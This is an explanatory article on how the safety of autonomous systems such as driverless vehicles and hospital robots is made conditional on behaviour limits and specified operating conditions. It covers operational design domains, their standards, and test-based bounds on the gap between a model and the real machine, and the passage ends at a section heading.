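# Trustworthiness of autonomous systems under defined operating conditions: setting limits on behaviour and specifying the conditions

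## What does it mean to trust an autonomous system only under stated conditions?

An autonomous system is a machine, or a combination of machines, software and people, that can act with little or no human supervision. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, planetary rovers and hospital robots. Showing that such a system is safe is usually harder than for an ordinary appliance, because the system chooses its own actions in surroundings that its designers did not build and cannot fully describe.

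A claim that an autonomous system is trustworthy is usually limited. It combines a behaviour limit, which is a bound on what the system may do, such as a top speed or a minimum distance from other objects, with the operating conditions in which that limit is enough. Operating conditions are everything about the surroundings, the users and the machine's own state that affects whether it behaves safely. For example, a driverless shuttle may count as safe on one mapped route in dry weather, with no claim about snow or the next town. Both parts are needed, because a speed limit does not protect anyone on a surface too slippery for the brakes, and describing the surface does not slow the vehicle.

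### Trust and trustworthiness

Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, describes trust as a psychological state in which a person accepts being vulnerable because they are confident that another agent will not exploit them. Trustworthiness is a property of the agent or machine, so people can trust a machine more or less than it deserves. Devitt notes that one visible blunder, such as an image classifier labelling wavy lines a starfish, can end people's trust in a program with a good record, even though the program is no less reliable than before. With a two-tonne machine, trusting it more than its record justifies is more dangerous than trusting it too little.

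Evidence about a machine bears directly on its trustworthiness and only indirectly on whether people trust it. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) treats trustworthiness as the result of an objective assessment against standards. It sorts the qualities that other writers have associated with the term into eight categories, including functionality, security, usability and ethical behaviour. Behaviour limits and stated conditions concern a narrower set of qualities, safety and reliability. Fairness and privacy also matter, but they require a different kind of evidence.

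In the survey by Chance and colleagues, the definition of reliability includes operating conditions, but the definition of safety does not. Reliability is the degree to which a system consistently performs specified functions "under specified conditions for a specified period of time". Safety, in a definition they take from the Trustworthy Software Foundation, is the ability to operate without causing harm to anything or anyone. An injury therefore counts as harm whether or not anyone had specified the conditions in which it happened. Anyone making a safety claim has to state the conditions under which it applies, and someone has to be accountable for whether those conditions hold.

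Devitt reaches a similar conclusion from philosophy. An employee who has passed a probation period, or a soldier who has finished basic training, has earned trust for certain activities among certain people, and extending that trust to other activities requires an argument. Similarly, a sailor can rely on a ship's compass until a carpenter fixes its housing with iron nails, which deflect the needle even though the needle itself is not faulty.

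### A guarantee with an "if" in it

Every engineering guarantee of safety is conditional. If the assumptions about the world hold, then the behaviour stays within its limits. The software engineer Michael Jackson worked out the standard account of such guarantees in the 1990s, much of it with Pamela Zave of AT&T Bell Laboratories. The account uses three separate descriptions.

- The requirement, R, states what the customer wants to be true in the world.
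- The specification, S, states how the machine must behave at its boundary with the world, using only what it can sense and control.
- The domain assumptions, W, state what is true of the world whatever the machine does.

The engineer's job is to show that

W, S ⊢ R

which reads "R follows from W and S". The letters vary. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E, for environment, where others write W, and *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which applies the scheme to machine learning, writes D, for domain. The turnstile symbol is more than decoration. It means that a reader can deduce R from W and S with no further knowledge of the world. Jackson rejects the looser reading, "if W and S are true then R is true", taken as one more factual statement, because that statement would itself be a claim about the environment. Under the strict reading every fact that the argument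 needs has to appear in W, where someone can check it.

Jackson gives the example of a lift. Passengers want the car to stop level with the floor, but the software can only switch a motor and read a sensor. It therefore relies on two facts about the equipment: the sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor is switched off. If the software switches the motor off when the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor.

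Now suppose that wear lets the car coast for twelve inches. The software still switches the motor off at the right instant, so it satisfies S exactly, but the passengers meet a step of nearly four inches. Jackson separates such failures from programming errors, since the result may be a disaster even if the hardware works and the software meets its specification. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, defines verification as checking a product against its specification and validation as checking it against what the user needs, so only validation would reveal the step.

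The false assumption may concern a different part of the machine from the one under study. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of an electronic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to set off. The software cannot detect this intention, so the designers have it release the brake when the engine speed rises. They assume that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator, but the air conditioner also raises the engine speed. On a hot day, the handbrake can therefore release while the car is stationary, even if every line of code is correct. Van Lamsweerde suggests a weaker rule that allows for the air conditioner, or a dedicated button, but either repair depends on the designers having considered the air conditioner.

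### A robot in a hospital corridor

A delivery robot shows the same structure on a small scale. It carries medicines from a hospital pharmacy to the wards along a corridor shared with staff, patients and visitors. The hazard is that a person steps out from behind a corner into its path, and the requirement R is that the robot stops before reaching them. Under the specification S, the robot must stay below a set speed near corners and brake as soon as its sensors detect someone. That speed is the behaviour limit, and it depends on the assumption in W that the floor gives the wheels at least a certain grip.

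The deduction holds on a dry floor. But if a cleaner has just mopped the corridor, the robot can approach the corner within its speed limit, detect the person on time, brake at once, and still slide into them. An investigator who compared the robot's log with S would find no violation.

The designers could not easily have included the floor's grip in S, because in Jackson's scheme a specification may refer only to things that the machine and the world share at their boundary. This robot can read its wheel speed and command its brakes, but it cannot sense the floor's grip until the wheels begin to slip. A designer could add a sensor for wet floors, but that would move the boundary and add an assumption about how well the sensor works.

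W also contains different kinds of statement, and van Lamsweerde's classification is useful because each kind fails in its own way. "Less friction means a longer stop" is a law of nature, which he calls a domain property. "The corridor floor is dry" is a domain hypothesis, which is usually but not always true. "Cleaners close a corridor before they mop it" is an expectation about people. No code can enforce it, so the hospital needs a written procedure and someone to see that the staff follow it.

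Another difficulty is that W has to describe the world as it will be once the machine is in use. Jackson warns that a new system can change its surroundings, especially human habits, in ways that are hard to predict. Nurses who have learned that the robot always stops may step out later and closer than they did when its designers were watching the corridor. An assumption about pedestrians that was true when written could then be false a month after installation because of the robot itself.

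A stricter limit on the robot's behaviour allows a weaker assumption about its surroundings. For example, a slower robot can tolerate a more slippery floor, and designers can calculate how slow it must be from measurements of how the real robot brakes. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) recommends that designers look for the weakest assumptions that still guarantee the specification, and that they choose assumptions the system can check efficiently while it runs. This advice guards against proving the robot safe by assuming that the corridor is always empty, which would be a valid deduction but useless to the hospital. Van Lamsweerde's version of the formula adds that the statements must be consistent with one another, because one can deduce anything from contradictory assumptions, including safety.

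### The written conditions and the actual ones

In road-vehicle engineering, the operational design domain, or ODD, is the written specification of the operating conditions in which a system is designed to work. The most widely quoted definition, from the standards body SAE International's taxonomy of driving automation, J3016, is the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, repeats this definition and notes that the conditions can include restrictions of place, time of day and environment. ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, contrasts a low-speed shuttle, whose ODD covers set urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, with a motorway system, whose ODD is a four-lane divided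 motorway in dry conditions.

A "level 5" car, at the far end of the scale, can drive anywhere. *Road Vehicles*, the international standard on specifying ODDs (ISO 34503), calls the ODD of such a system unlimited. A guarantee of the car's behaviour would have almost no conditions, and its makers would have to justify that guarantee for everywhere the car could drive.

The operational domain is the set of conditions that the system actually meets in use, whether or not the ODD lists them. Aviation guidance gives the term another meaning. If the hospital robot's ODD covers dry indoor corridors, a wet floor lies outside the ODD but becomes part of the operational domain as soon as somebody spills water. Under University of York guidance on autonomous vehicles, developers must show that the vehicle is safe within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches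 a safe state. If they cannot show that it is safe within the defined conditions, they may have to narrow them.

An assumption can also fail while the robot is inside its ODD, which is harder to notice than the robot leaving it. The document specifies a dry floor, but the braking argument needs grip, and it is also an assumption that a dry floor provides it. A freshly polished floor is dry and slippery. A robot on that floor is within its ODD and no check for water will raise an alarm, but W is false.

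With components that learn from data, such gaps can open without anyone making a decision. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example of an object classifier whose developers assumed good lighting, perhaps because of their sensors or training images. The classifier may miss its safety requirements in low light, so the guidance tells developers to record the assumption and monitor it in use. Trained components also depend on their inputs continuing to resemble the training data. *tl;dr* (2024), a paper on AI and software engineering, counts this drift in the data among the new kinds of assumption that AI adds.

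### Why proof before use fits some worlds better than others

The traditional way to earn confidence in a critical system is to verify it completely at design time, before release. Sifakis (2018) writes in *Autonomous Systems* that the standards ISO 26262, for cars, and DO-178B, for airborne software, require conclusive evidence of trustworthiness based on a rigorous design method. He argues that this approach suits small, centralised systems in predictable environments, but that autonomous systems are moving out of such environments.

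In the terms used above, his comparison of five machines shows that design-time verification fails when nobody can write W in full. A thermostat deals with one room and one heater, its readings need no interpretation, and a controller with two modes covers everything it will ever do. An automatic train shuttle is more complicated but still works with numbers for position and speed, and its designers can usually fix a controller for the safety properties in advance. A chess robot makes far harder decisions than either, but its rules never change and it can see the whole board. A football-playing robot has to act in real time against moving opponents, but its rules are also fixed. A driverless car has a changing number of vehicles and obstacles around it, and traffic rules are hard to formalise. If the difficulty of the decisions were the obstacle to verification, the chess robot would be a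 worse case than the car.

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) quotes the British Highway Code's advice not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. To turn that advice into a specification, an engineer has to assume something about what the other driver might do. If the driver does something else, the safety of the whole system is in question. The paper observes that most automated-driving systems under consideration for deployment rely on a carefully defined operational design domain (ODD) to keep specification manageable.

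By Sifakis's standard, a trustworthy system behaves as expected despite design errors, hardware failures, attacks and "any kind of unpredictable events". Taken literally, this standard allows no conditions, and no finite body of evidence could show that a system meets it. The engineering method he describes is more modest. Engineers first prove that a model of the system meets its critical goals, assuming that the environment is reliable and to some extent predictable. They then list the harmful events that could break this assumption and design a way to detect, isolate and recover from each one.

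The second step needs a list, but for a car that list is never complete. Sifakis reproduces an American typology of 37 pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4 per cent of light-vehicle crashes. Its first entry, "Vehicle Failure", would need a long analysis of its own, and its last, "Other", does not specify a scenario.

When a system relies on learned perception, proving that the stated conditions always hold can be infeasible. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) separates the sensor and the neural network that interprets its data from the rest of the system. It then analyses the rest to compute the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the system keeps its safety property. A complete proof would also have to show that the network always satisfies this assumption. The paper calls that infeasible because the network is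 too complex, and the sensor and the random conditions outside are too hard to model. The method instead checks the assumption against the network's outputs while the system runs.

Sifakis concludes that the trend towards autonomy makes the existing standards obsolete, but his argument supports only the narrower claim that an open environment removes the grounds for believing, on the day of release, that W will always hold. A proof that R follows from W and S is still valid in a busy street, and the hospital would be foolish to buy a robot without one. Sifakis proposes recovery mechanisms that adapt during operation, though by his account these were still far from a rigorous design method. Chance and colleagues report a related view, that full proof at design time is intractable for complex, highly automated systems and that some verification must move into operation. They add that this raises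 an unresolved problem, since a checker that runs alongside the system needs an independent way to tell right behaviour from wrong. The delivery robot's checker, for example, would have to determine how much grip the floor has before the wheels start to slide.

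## How are operating conditions defined and documented?

The conditions for safe use must be written precisely enough for a person or a program to check whether they hold. "Good weather" is too vague, because two people can look at the same sky and disagree. An operational design domain (ODD) therefore divides the conditions into attributes, such as rainfall or lane width, and gives each a permitted range. The attributes usually come from a taxonomy, a standard list arranged from the general to the specific. Many vehicles can share one taxonomy, even though each ODD covers only what a single system can handle.

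### Attributes and permitted ranges

*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) sorts the attributes for road vehicles into three groups, and the international standard *Road Vehicles* keeps the same three.

- Scenery covers whatever stays in one place, such as roads, junctions, signs, tunnels and school zones.
- Environmental conditions cover weather, fog, smoke, light, and the wireless and positioning signals that a vehicle may need.
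- Dynamic elements cover other traffic and the automated vehicle itself.

Traffic lights and opening bridges count as scenery because they stay in one place, even though their state changes. A parked car still counts as traffic. The automated vehicle's own speed is also an attribute, so an ODD can include a limit on behaviour.

Each attribute needs a unit and a way of measuring it. In Khastgir's suggested bands, rain is light below 2.5 mm an hour, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50 and violent up to 100. An ODD that allows only light rain therefore has a testable limit of 2.5 mm an hour. But rainfall varies within seconds and over tens of metres, so the limit also needs a stated averaging period and area. Otherwise a vehicle could meet a burst well above its limit while the nearest rain gauge shows light rain.

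Fog is harder to specify. People usually describe it by visibility, but Khastgir points out that visibility measures human sight and applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), by the British transport innovation centre Connected Places Catapult, compares describing weather by its physical properties with describing it by its effects. Physical properties such as droplet size relate more directly to a vehicle's sensors, but available forecasts and historical records do not contain them in enough detail. Effects such as visibility distance are easier to look up and understand, but the same weather can affect two sensors differently.

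Even a specialist document can get a unit wrong. One of Khastgir's sample ODDs permits bends with a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 m, which literally means a radius of less than two millimetres. The intended limit was presumably a curvature of up to 1/500 per metre, or a radius of at least 500 metres. An engineer would guess this, but a program that applied the text as written would reject every road bend.

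### Relations between attributes

A vehicle may be able to handle rain and a speed of 70 km/h separately, but not together. *Road Vehicles* gives an example of such a relation, in which the maximum speed is 70 km/h without rain and 40 km/h with it.

A list of separate ranges cannot express this. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) builds an ODD from statements of the form

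A ⋈ d

where A is an attribute, d is a value, and ⋈ stands for a comparison such as =, < or ≥. "Road type = motorway" is one such statement, and each statement is true or false at a given time and place. If every statement concerns a single attribute and all of them must hold, the permitted conditions form a box, in which any permitted speed can go with any permitted weather. The rain rule cuts a corner off the box:

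(no rain and speed ≤ 70 km/h) or (rain and speed ≤ 40 km/h)

If operating conditions can only be written as a separate fixed range for each variable, the speed limit has to be the same in all weather, either 40 km/h, which is needlessly slow on dry days, or 70 km/h, which is unsafe in the rain.

Khastgir writes the same sample operational design domain (ODD) as a checklist and as a set of sentences. The checklist has a "yes" beside motorways, while the sentences allow motorways except in rain. An operator with only the checklist could send the vehicle onto a motorway in the rain.

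Sentences can lose information too. Khastgir also gives an ODD from the Capri project's off-road trial at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, both as a checklist and in sentences. The checklist allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", while the sentences allow both without mentioning depth. Only the sentences include the limits on wind (15 m/s) and rainfall (10 mm an hour). A reader would need both versions to know the conditions for that trial.

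Relations can also involve time and place. *Road Vehicles* gives the example of a vehicle that can tolerate heavy rain for up to two minutes. Connected Places Catapult considers a rule against using rural roads at night, which would need separate maps for day and night if the author could only draw boundaries on maps. If the highway authority builds a roundabout inside such a boundary, or geofence, the roundabout becomes part of the ODD without anyone editing the document. Connected Places Catapult therefore recommends that the ODD specify which changes to the roads are acceptable and treat any others as an ODD exit.

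For vehicles that drive without a human ready to take over, Connected Places Catapult proposes that the ODD contain only conditions that someone can predict before the vehicle enters them. Under this rule, an ODD could specify daylight but could not exclude being overtaken on a motorway, because another driver could overtake at any moment. Excluding cyclists may be reasonable on a private road that cyclists cannot enter, but not on an ordinary street. The rule prevents a developer from excluding a hazard that the vehicle will still encounter.

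### The main documents and their current editions

SAE standard J3016 gives the usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) but not a full list of attributes. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) still cited the standard's April 2021 edition in August 2026. In April 2020, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group that works with SAE, followed the definition with a best-practice document, AVSC00002202004, which offers common terms for describing an ODD and a framework for applying them.

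BSI published the first edition of PAS 1883, the taxonomy Khastgir wrote, in August 2020. It listed attributes but set no format for the finished ODD. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles*, built on PAS 1883 and added rules for writing the definition, including how to state what is allowed, what is excluded and what depends on something else. Its first edition, from August 2023, is still current.

BSI then rewrote PAS 1883 to fit the international standard, ISO 34503. The new edition, *Operational design domain* (March 2025), is a guide to applying ISO 34503 and leaves out the material that the international standard replaced. According to the published scope of the draft, *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the guide would include detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain over time and distance, and extra attributes for types of motor vehicle and vulnerable road users. A citation of "PAS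 1883" is ambiguous without the year, because the 2020 edition is a specification and the 2025 edition is a guide.

*Road Vehicles* also distinguishes two kinds of operational domain. The target operational domain is the set of conditions in the place where an operator wants to use the vehicle, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. A city council can define its target domain before choosing a vehicle, then compare it with each manufacturer's ODD. The standard describes the target domain as often larger than the ODD, but a few lines later it confusingly expects the ODD to contain the whole target domain. Either way, if the city has conditions that the ODD leaves out, the vehicle needs additional safety measures for them.

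ASAM (2025) provides OpenODD, a machine-readable format for describing an operational design domain (ODD). ASAM released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025. OpenODD is a data model that describes how the parts of an ODD fit together and does not depend on any one program. Developers can store an ODD as a spreadsheet, a plain-text YAML file, or a file in ASAM's language for describing test scenarios, and can convert between them. OpenODD does not require a particular taxonomy, so developers can use it to write an ODD with the attributes from ISO 34503.

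ASAM's earlier concept paper compares an ODD to a database query. A program takes any possible situation and returns whether it is inside or outside the ODD. Engineers can use this to select test scenarios, or to find which scenarios a new version of the ODD adds or removes. But two ODDs written in the same format can still define a term differently. In one of the paper's examples, "heavy rain" means more than 5 mm an hour with drops wider than 1 mm, whereas Khastgir's definition starts at 7.6 mm an hour. A shower of 6 mm an hour could therefore be outside one ODD and inside another, even if both exclude heavy rain.

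ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Andreas Richter, an engineering program manager at Volkswagen, told an ASAM seminar in 2026 that people in the industry do not always distinguish clearly between an ODD, a taxonomy, a service area and a scenario.

### What may a reader assume about an attribute that the document leaves out?

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) defines a permissive ODD as one that includes everything except what is explicitly excluded, and a restrictive ODD as one that includes only what is explicitly listed. Suppose that the delivery robot's ODD is based on a taxonomy of corridor features that includes swing doors, but the ODD does not mention them. The robot may go through a swing door if the ODD is permissive, but not if it is restrictive.

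ASAM's concept paper describes the extreme case of a blank ODD, which allows everything in the taxonomy in permissive mode and nothing in restrictive mode. The choice of mode is therefore one of only two entries that the paper makes compulsory, along with the reference to a taxonomy.

Omissions are also more dangerous under the permissive convention than under the restrictive one. If a restrictive ODD leaves out swing doors, a robot that recognises them should stop at the first one, and the hospital will find the omission on the first day. Under a permissive ODD, the robot will try to go through, and the hospital may find out from a collision. In a similar road example from ASAM, a permissive ODD that does not mention lane width amounts to a claim that the vehicle can handle every width in the taxonomy, including lanes of 1.5 metres, which are too narrow for most vehicles. The restrictive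 convention is the better default for a safety claim, although it leads to longer documents and more unnecessary stops. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* supports only restrictive ODDs for now.

Many documents mix the two. Under *Road Vehicles*, an author who names a general attribute also accepts everything below it in the taxonomy. For example, allowing "rainfall" also allows cloudbursts, so if the vehicle can cope only with light rain, the author has to state that limit. Likewise, naming a zone includes everything inside it that the author does not exclude. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which adapts the idea to farm machinery, explicitly combines the two. Any unmentioned attribute is outside the ODD, but mentioning an attribute includes all its unmentioned sub-attributes.

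Neither convention can deal with a feature that is missing from the taxonomy. A restrictive rule has to apply only to the attributes in the taxonomy. Otherwise it would exclude every corridor, because no ODD mentions the colour of the walls. ASAM accepts that no taxonomy can list everything. If the hospital's taxonomy has no entry for grip, the dry but slippery polished floor is inside the ODD under either convention. People have to find such omissions by reviewing the taxonomy.

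### How aviation, railways and shipping differ

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses these terms differently. In its guidance on machine learning, the "operational domain" is the conditions in which a whole AI-based system should work, and the "ODD" applies only to the machine-learning part inside it. For a landing aid, the operational domain could cover runway types, weather and approach angles, while the ODD could cover the image brightness and distances at which a neural network should be able to find the runway in a camera image.

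Both of EASA's terms describe what designers intend, so a road engineer who reads "operational domain" in an aviation document could mistake a specification for a record of the real world. Separating the two terms is still useful, because rain on the approach affects the network only by changing the image it receives, and someone has to work out what that change is.

In *New definition and specification of Operational Design Condition for autonomous railway system*, Louhichi and Sassi (2023) advise checking that if a train's ODD includes rain, each component can work in that rain with an acceptable failure rate. They build the ODD from an analysis of hazards. If the risk from a hazard is acceptable, they include the conditions that keep it acceptable in the ODD. If it is not, they define a smaller "sub-ODD" for that hazard, add protective measures and reassess the risk. The final ODD combines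 the restrictions from all the sub-ODDs.

Louhichi and Sassi argue that even this does not make a train safe to use, because a sensor can miss something or a staff member can misunderstand what the system is doing while the train is within its ODD. They therefore adopt a broader term, the operational design condition (ODC), which they credit to Khastgir. An ODC combines the ODD with the capabilities of the system and of the people involved, so it is closer to the full set of operating conditions.

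The broader term matters most when something breaks. Louhichi and Sassi borrow Colwell's idea of a "restricted" ODD, which changes while the train is running. The ODD stays as its designers wrote it, but a train that has lost a sensor can work in fewer conditions. They apply the same idea to the ODC, adding the operator's current capabilities, so a drowsy supervisor could limit what the train may do, just as a faulty camera could.

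The term is now also used for road vehicles. *Road Vehicles* has an annex on ODCs, which adds aspects internal to the vehicle. The open-source project OpenODC follows GB/T 45312, a 2025 Chinese national standard that uses ODC for automated driving. For ships, Louhichi and Sassi describe a different concept, the operational envelope. It specifies the conditions and how people and automation divide control, because autonomous ships will always combine the two.

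### A written ODD for the delivery robot

The hospital's robot needs a much shorter document than a car. The values below are illustrative, and the document uses the restrictive convention.

| Attribute | Permitted range | Can the robot sense it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | Mapped ground-floor corridors between the pharmacy and the wards | Yes, by matching its laser scan to the map |
| Clear width | At least 1.8 m | Yes, with the laser scanner |
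| Floor slope | At most 3 per cent | Yes, with a tilt sensor |
| Water on the floor | None | No; cleaners report it |
| Floor grip | Friction coefficient of at least 0.4 with the robot's tyres | Not before the wheels slip; maintenance staff measure it after polishing |
| Light at floor level | At least 50 lux | Yes, with a light sensor |
| People within 5 m | At most six, on foot, in wheelchairs or in beds | Partly; it cannot see around corners |
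| Robot's speed | At most 1.0 m/s | Yes, from its wheels |

**Relation:** when the light is below 100 lux, the robot's speed must not exceed 0.5 m/s.

Listing grip separately from water puts a slippery polished floor outside the ODD, but the robot still cannot detect it. The robot can sense five of the eight attributes and part of a sixth, but its braking depends on the two it cannot sense. The hospital therefore has to provide that information, and the ODD is only as reliable as the cleaners' reports and the maintenance team's measurements. *Road Vehicles* similarly lets a safety operator or dispatcher, rather than the vehicle, monitor the attributes during road trials.

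The relation uses light because the robot can measure light and slow down by itself. A rule to slow down on slippery floors would be just as sensible, but the robot could apply it only if somebody sent it the latest grip measurement.

The limit on people has no exception for those who step out from behind a corner. Such an exception would be unreasonable by Connected Places Catapult's test, because nobody can predict before the robot enters the corridor whether someone will step out. The robot has to be able to cope when someone does.

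### Conditions, scenarios and required behaviour

An ODD lists conditions, and a scenario describes particular events, usually within those conditions, including what people do. A required behaviour is what the system must do in response. In the hospital example, the table above is the ODD, "A nurse steps out 1.5 metres ahead while the robot is moving at 1.0 m/s in 200 lux" is a scenario, and "The robot stops before it reaches her" is the required behaviour.

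One ODD can produce many scenarios. The nurse could step out at 3 metres or at 1 metre, alone or behind a bed, without changing the ODD. A scenario can also lie outside the ODD. If the light falls to 30 lux, the same encounter tests whether the robot recognises that it should not be running. Under *Road Vehicles*, testing should cover conditions inside the ODD, at its boundary and outside it, and should check whether the system refuses to start where it should not operate.

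*Road Vehicles* describes how testers turn an ODD into a concrete test. They choose the automated vehicle's desired behaviour from a library, add the actions of other people and vehicles and the events that trigger those actions, and then refine the result into the test. The choice of behaviours matters as much as the ODD, but a taxonomy of conditions gives testers little help in choosing them.

Shinde and colleagues, of the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, try to fill this gap. They argue that an ODD describes where a vehicle may drive but not what it must be shown to do there. Without an agreed list of behaviours, they write, engineers do not know what their tests have to cover, and different teams mean different things by compliance. Their taxonomy contains 21 behaviours: eight for highways (such as merging), eight for urban roads (such as an unprotected left turn), and five for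 "hubs", the depots where trucks queue and dock.

One scheme describes what a vehicle does at three levels. A manoeuvre is a physical action, such as braking. A behaviour has a purpose, such as changing lanes to avoid an obstacle. A competency, a term from a 2021 AVSC document, adds the conditions and a measure of success, such as changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap. Testers can pass or fail a vehicle only at the competency level. For a hospital robot, a competency could be stopping at least 0.3 metres short of a person who steps out 1.5 metres ahead, when travelling at 1.0 m/s on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4.

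To generate tests, Shinde and colleagues combine each behaviour with the conditions. They use a model from the German PEGASUS project that divides the conditions into six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. In their notation,

S(b, ω) = b ⊗ ω, where ω ∈ Ω₁ × … × Ω₆

Here b is a behaviour, Ω₁ to Ω₆ are the possible settings of the six layers, ω is one choice of setting from each layer, and S is the resulting family of scenarios. The symbol ⊗ means placing the behaviour in those conditions.

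In their worked example, the behaviour is a truck's lane change on a rainy night. The road has three lanes, each 3.6 metres wide, and a friction coefficient of 0.6. Another vehicle cuts into the target lane 1.5 seconds from a collision. To pass, the truck must keep a minimum time gap 20 per cent longer than usual because of the rain and darkness, a figure they give only as an illustration. It must also limit its sideways acceleration and settle near the centre of the new lane within three seconds.

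The formula combines every setting with every other, producing the box described earlier, so testers still have to apply relations such as "no motorways in rain" to mark the combinations outside the ODD. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Only five settings for each layer would give 15,625 combinations for each behaviour and 328,125 for all 21. Shinde and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing earlier research that found a gap between the number of scenarios needed statistically and the number that anyone can run. They leave a measure of the tests' coverage of the behaviours to future work.

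Their central argument is sound, but existing standards already include part of it. *Road Vehicles* separates conditions from behaviour, and Khastgir's taxonomy allows an ODD to include abilities such as changing lanes or turning right. The new contributions are the list and a common template for its entries. The template records what triggers the behaviour, when it begins and ends, what the vehicle must detect, how to measure success, and how the conditions change the requirements.

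There is less evidence that these are the right 21 behaviours. Shinde and colleagues call the taxonomy illustrative, incomplete and one of many possible ways to group behaviours. They count its use in their own trajectory-planning system as validation, but that shows only that engineers can use the list, not that it covers what a truck needs to do. They also wrongly claim that hubs have the highest proportion of behaviours that combine steering and speed control. Their table shows one in five for hubs, compared with two in eight for urban roads and three in eight for highways.

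## How can the gap between a model and the real machine set a limit on behaviour?

Engineers usually calculate a behaviour limit on a model, because a model costs little to run and a crash in it hurts nobody. But no real machine behaves exactly as its model predicts, so a limit that is safe in the model may not protect people from the machine. To allow for this, engineers can measure how far the machine departs from the model, assume the largest departure could happen at any time, and tighten the limit enough to keep the machine safe even then.

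### A speed limit from braking tests

Suppose that the hospital's delivery robot is approaching a blind corner. The figures in this example are illustrative. The robot first detects a person when they are 1.5 m ahead, it has to stop at least 0.2 m short of them, and it takes 0.3 s to react. It keeps its speed v while reacting and then slows down at a constant rate a, so it stops in time if

0.3v + v²/(2a) ≤ 1.3

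The first term is the distance the robot covers while reacting, and the second is its braking distance.

The manufacturer's model predicts braking of 1.5 m/s², which gives a speed limit of about 1.58 m/s. The engineers then test the real robot's braking many times, and in the worst test it brakes at only 1.0 m/s². They take the largest prediction error, 0.5 m/s², as the model gap. Allowing for this gap lowers the speed limit to about 1.34 m/s, which slows the hospital's deliveries.

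Ignoring the gap would be dangerous. A robot that reached the corner at 1.58 m/s and braked at 1.0 m/s² would need 1.71 m to stop. It would hit a person standing 1.5 m away at about 0.65 m/s.

The new limit applies only to the kinds of floor the engineers tested. If every test was on dry vinyl, nobody knows how the robot brakes on fresh polish. If it braked at only 0.6 m/s² there, it would need 1.90 m to stop from 1.34 m/s. The robot's ODD sets a lower maximum speed of 1.0 m/s, at which braking of 0.5 m/s² is enough. That would protect people on some untested floors, but the engineers could not say which ones without measuring the braking there. The calculation also assumes that the person stands still after stepping out, because predicting how people move requires other methods.

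### How far can engineers trust the worst of N tests?

The robot's next stop could be worse than all its earlier ones, however many times it has braked. Scenario theory, a branch of optimisation, gives a bound on how likely that is.

Choose a small probability ε, and let q be the error that a share 1 − ε of all possible tests would not exceed. The largest of N measured errors falls short of q only if all N errors do. Each test has a probability of at most 1 − ε of falling short, so N independent tests all fall short with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^N. The engineers can therefore have a confidence of at least

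1 − (1 − ε)^N

that the largest measured error covers a share 1 − ε of future errors. The two probabilities have different meanings. The share 1 − ε concerns the next stop, while the confidence concerns whether the engineers were unlucky in the tests they happened to run.

After 20 braking tests, testers can be 95 per cent confident that at least about 86 per cent of future stops will be no worse than the worst one tested. To raise that share to 99 per cent with the same confidence, they need 299 tests. To include all but one stop in a million, they need about three million tests, which is more than any hospital could carry out.

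The formula holds whatever the shape of the error distribution, but only if the tests are independent and are run under the same conditions as later use. Twenty stops on one afternoon, with the same load on the same stretch of floor, are closer to one test repeated twenty times than to twenty independent tests.

### From a braking figure to a whole controller

*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) applied this reasoning to robots that steer around obstacles. Akella and colleagues wanted to test a controller, the software that chooses the robot's movements, entirely in simulation. They needed hardware tests beforehand only to measure the simulation's error.

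The same simple model represents both a four-legged robot and small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech. The model contains only a position and a heading, and its commands are a forward speed and a turning rate. The method has four steps.

1. Send the robot to a random place, give it a random command, and record its position and heading one model step later. A step is 0.033 s for the wheeled robots and 0.1 s for the four-legged one.
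2. Compare each result with the model's prediction, and take the largest difference as the model gap, Λ.
3. Enlarge the model by adding a random disturbance of size up to Λ to every step.
4. Run candidate controllers on the enlarged model through random obstacle courses, and keep one that almost always avoids a crash.

For the wheeled robots, 600 samples gave a gap of 0.198. By the formula above, this covers 99.5 per cent of one-step errors with 95 per cent confidence. Akella and colleagues collected 2,400 samples in total, and 0.198 was above the 99.5th percentile of the full set. For the four-legged robot, they took 100 samples, enough to cover 97 per cent of errors with the same confidence.

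They then looked for controllers that would avoid crashing for 200 steps in at least 99 per cent of random courses, again with 95 per cent confidence. The courses for the wheeled robots had ten fixed obstacles and three moving ones. The paper reports 300 simulated runs per controller in one place and 500 in another, but 300 are enough for this claim. The group tried at least ten sets of controllers for each machine, which raises the chance that a poor one passes by luck. A further 20,000 simulated runs of each chosen controller supported the result.

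Finally, the controllers ran on the real machines without adjustment. The wheeled robots completed all 40 of their random test courses, and the four-legged robot completed all 10.

### Do the hardware tests confirm the claim?

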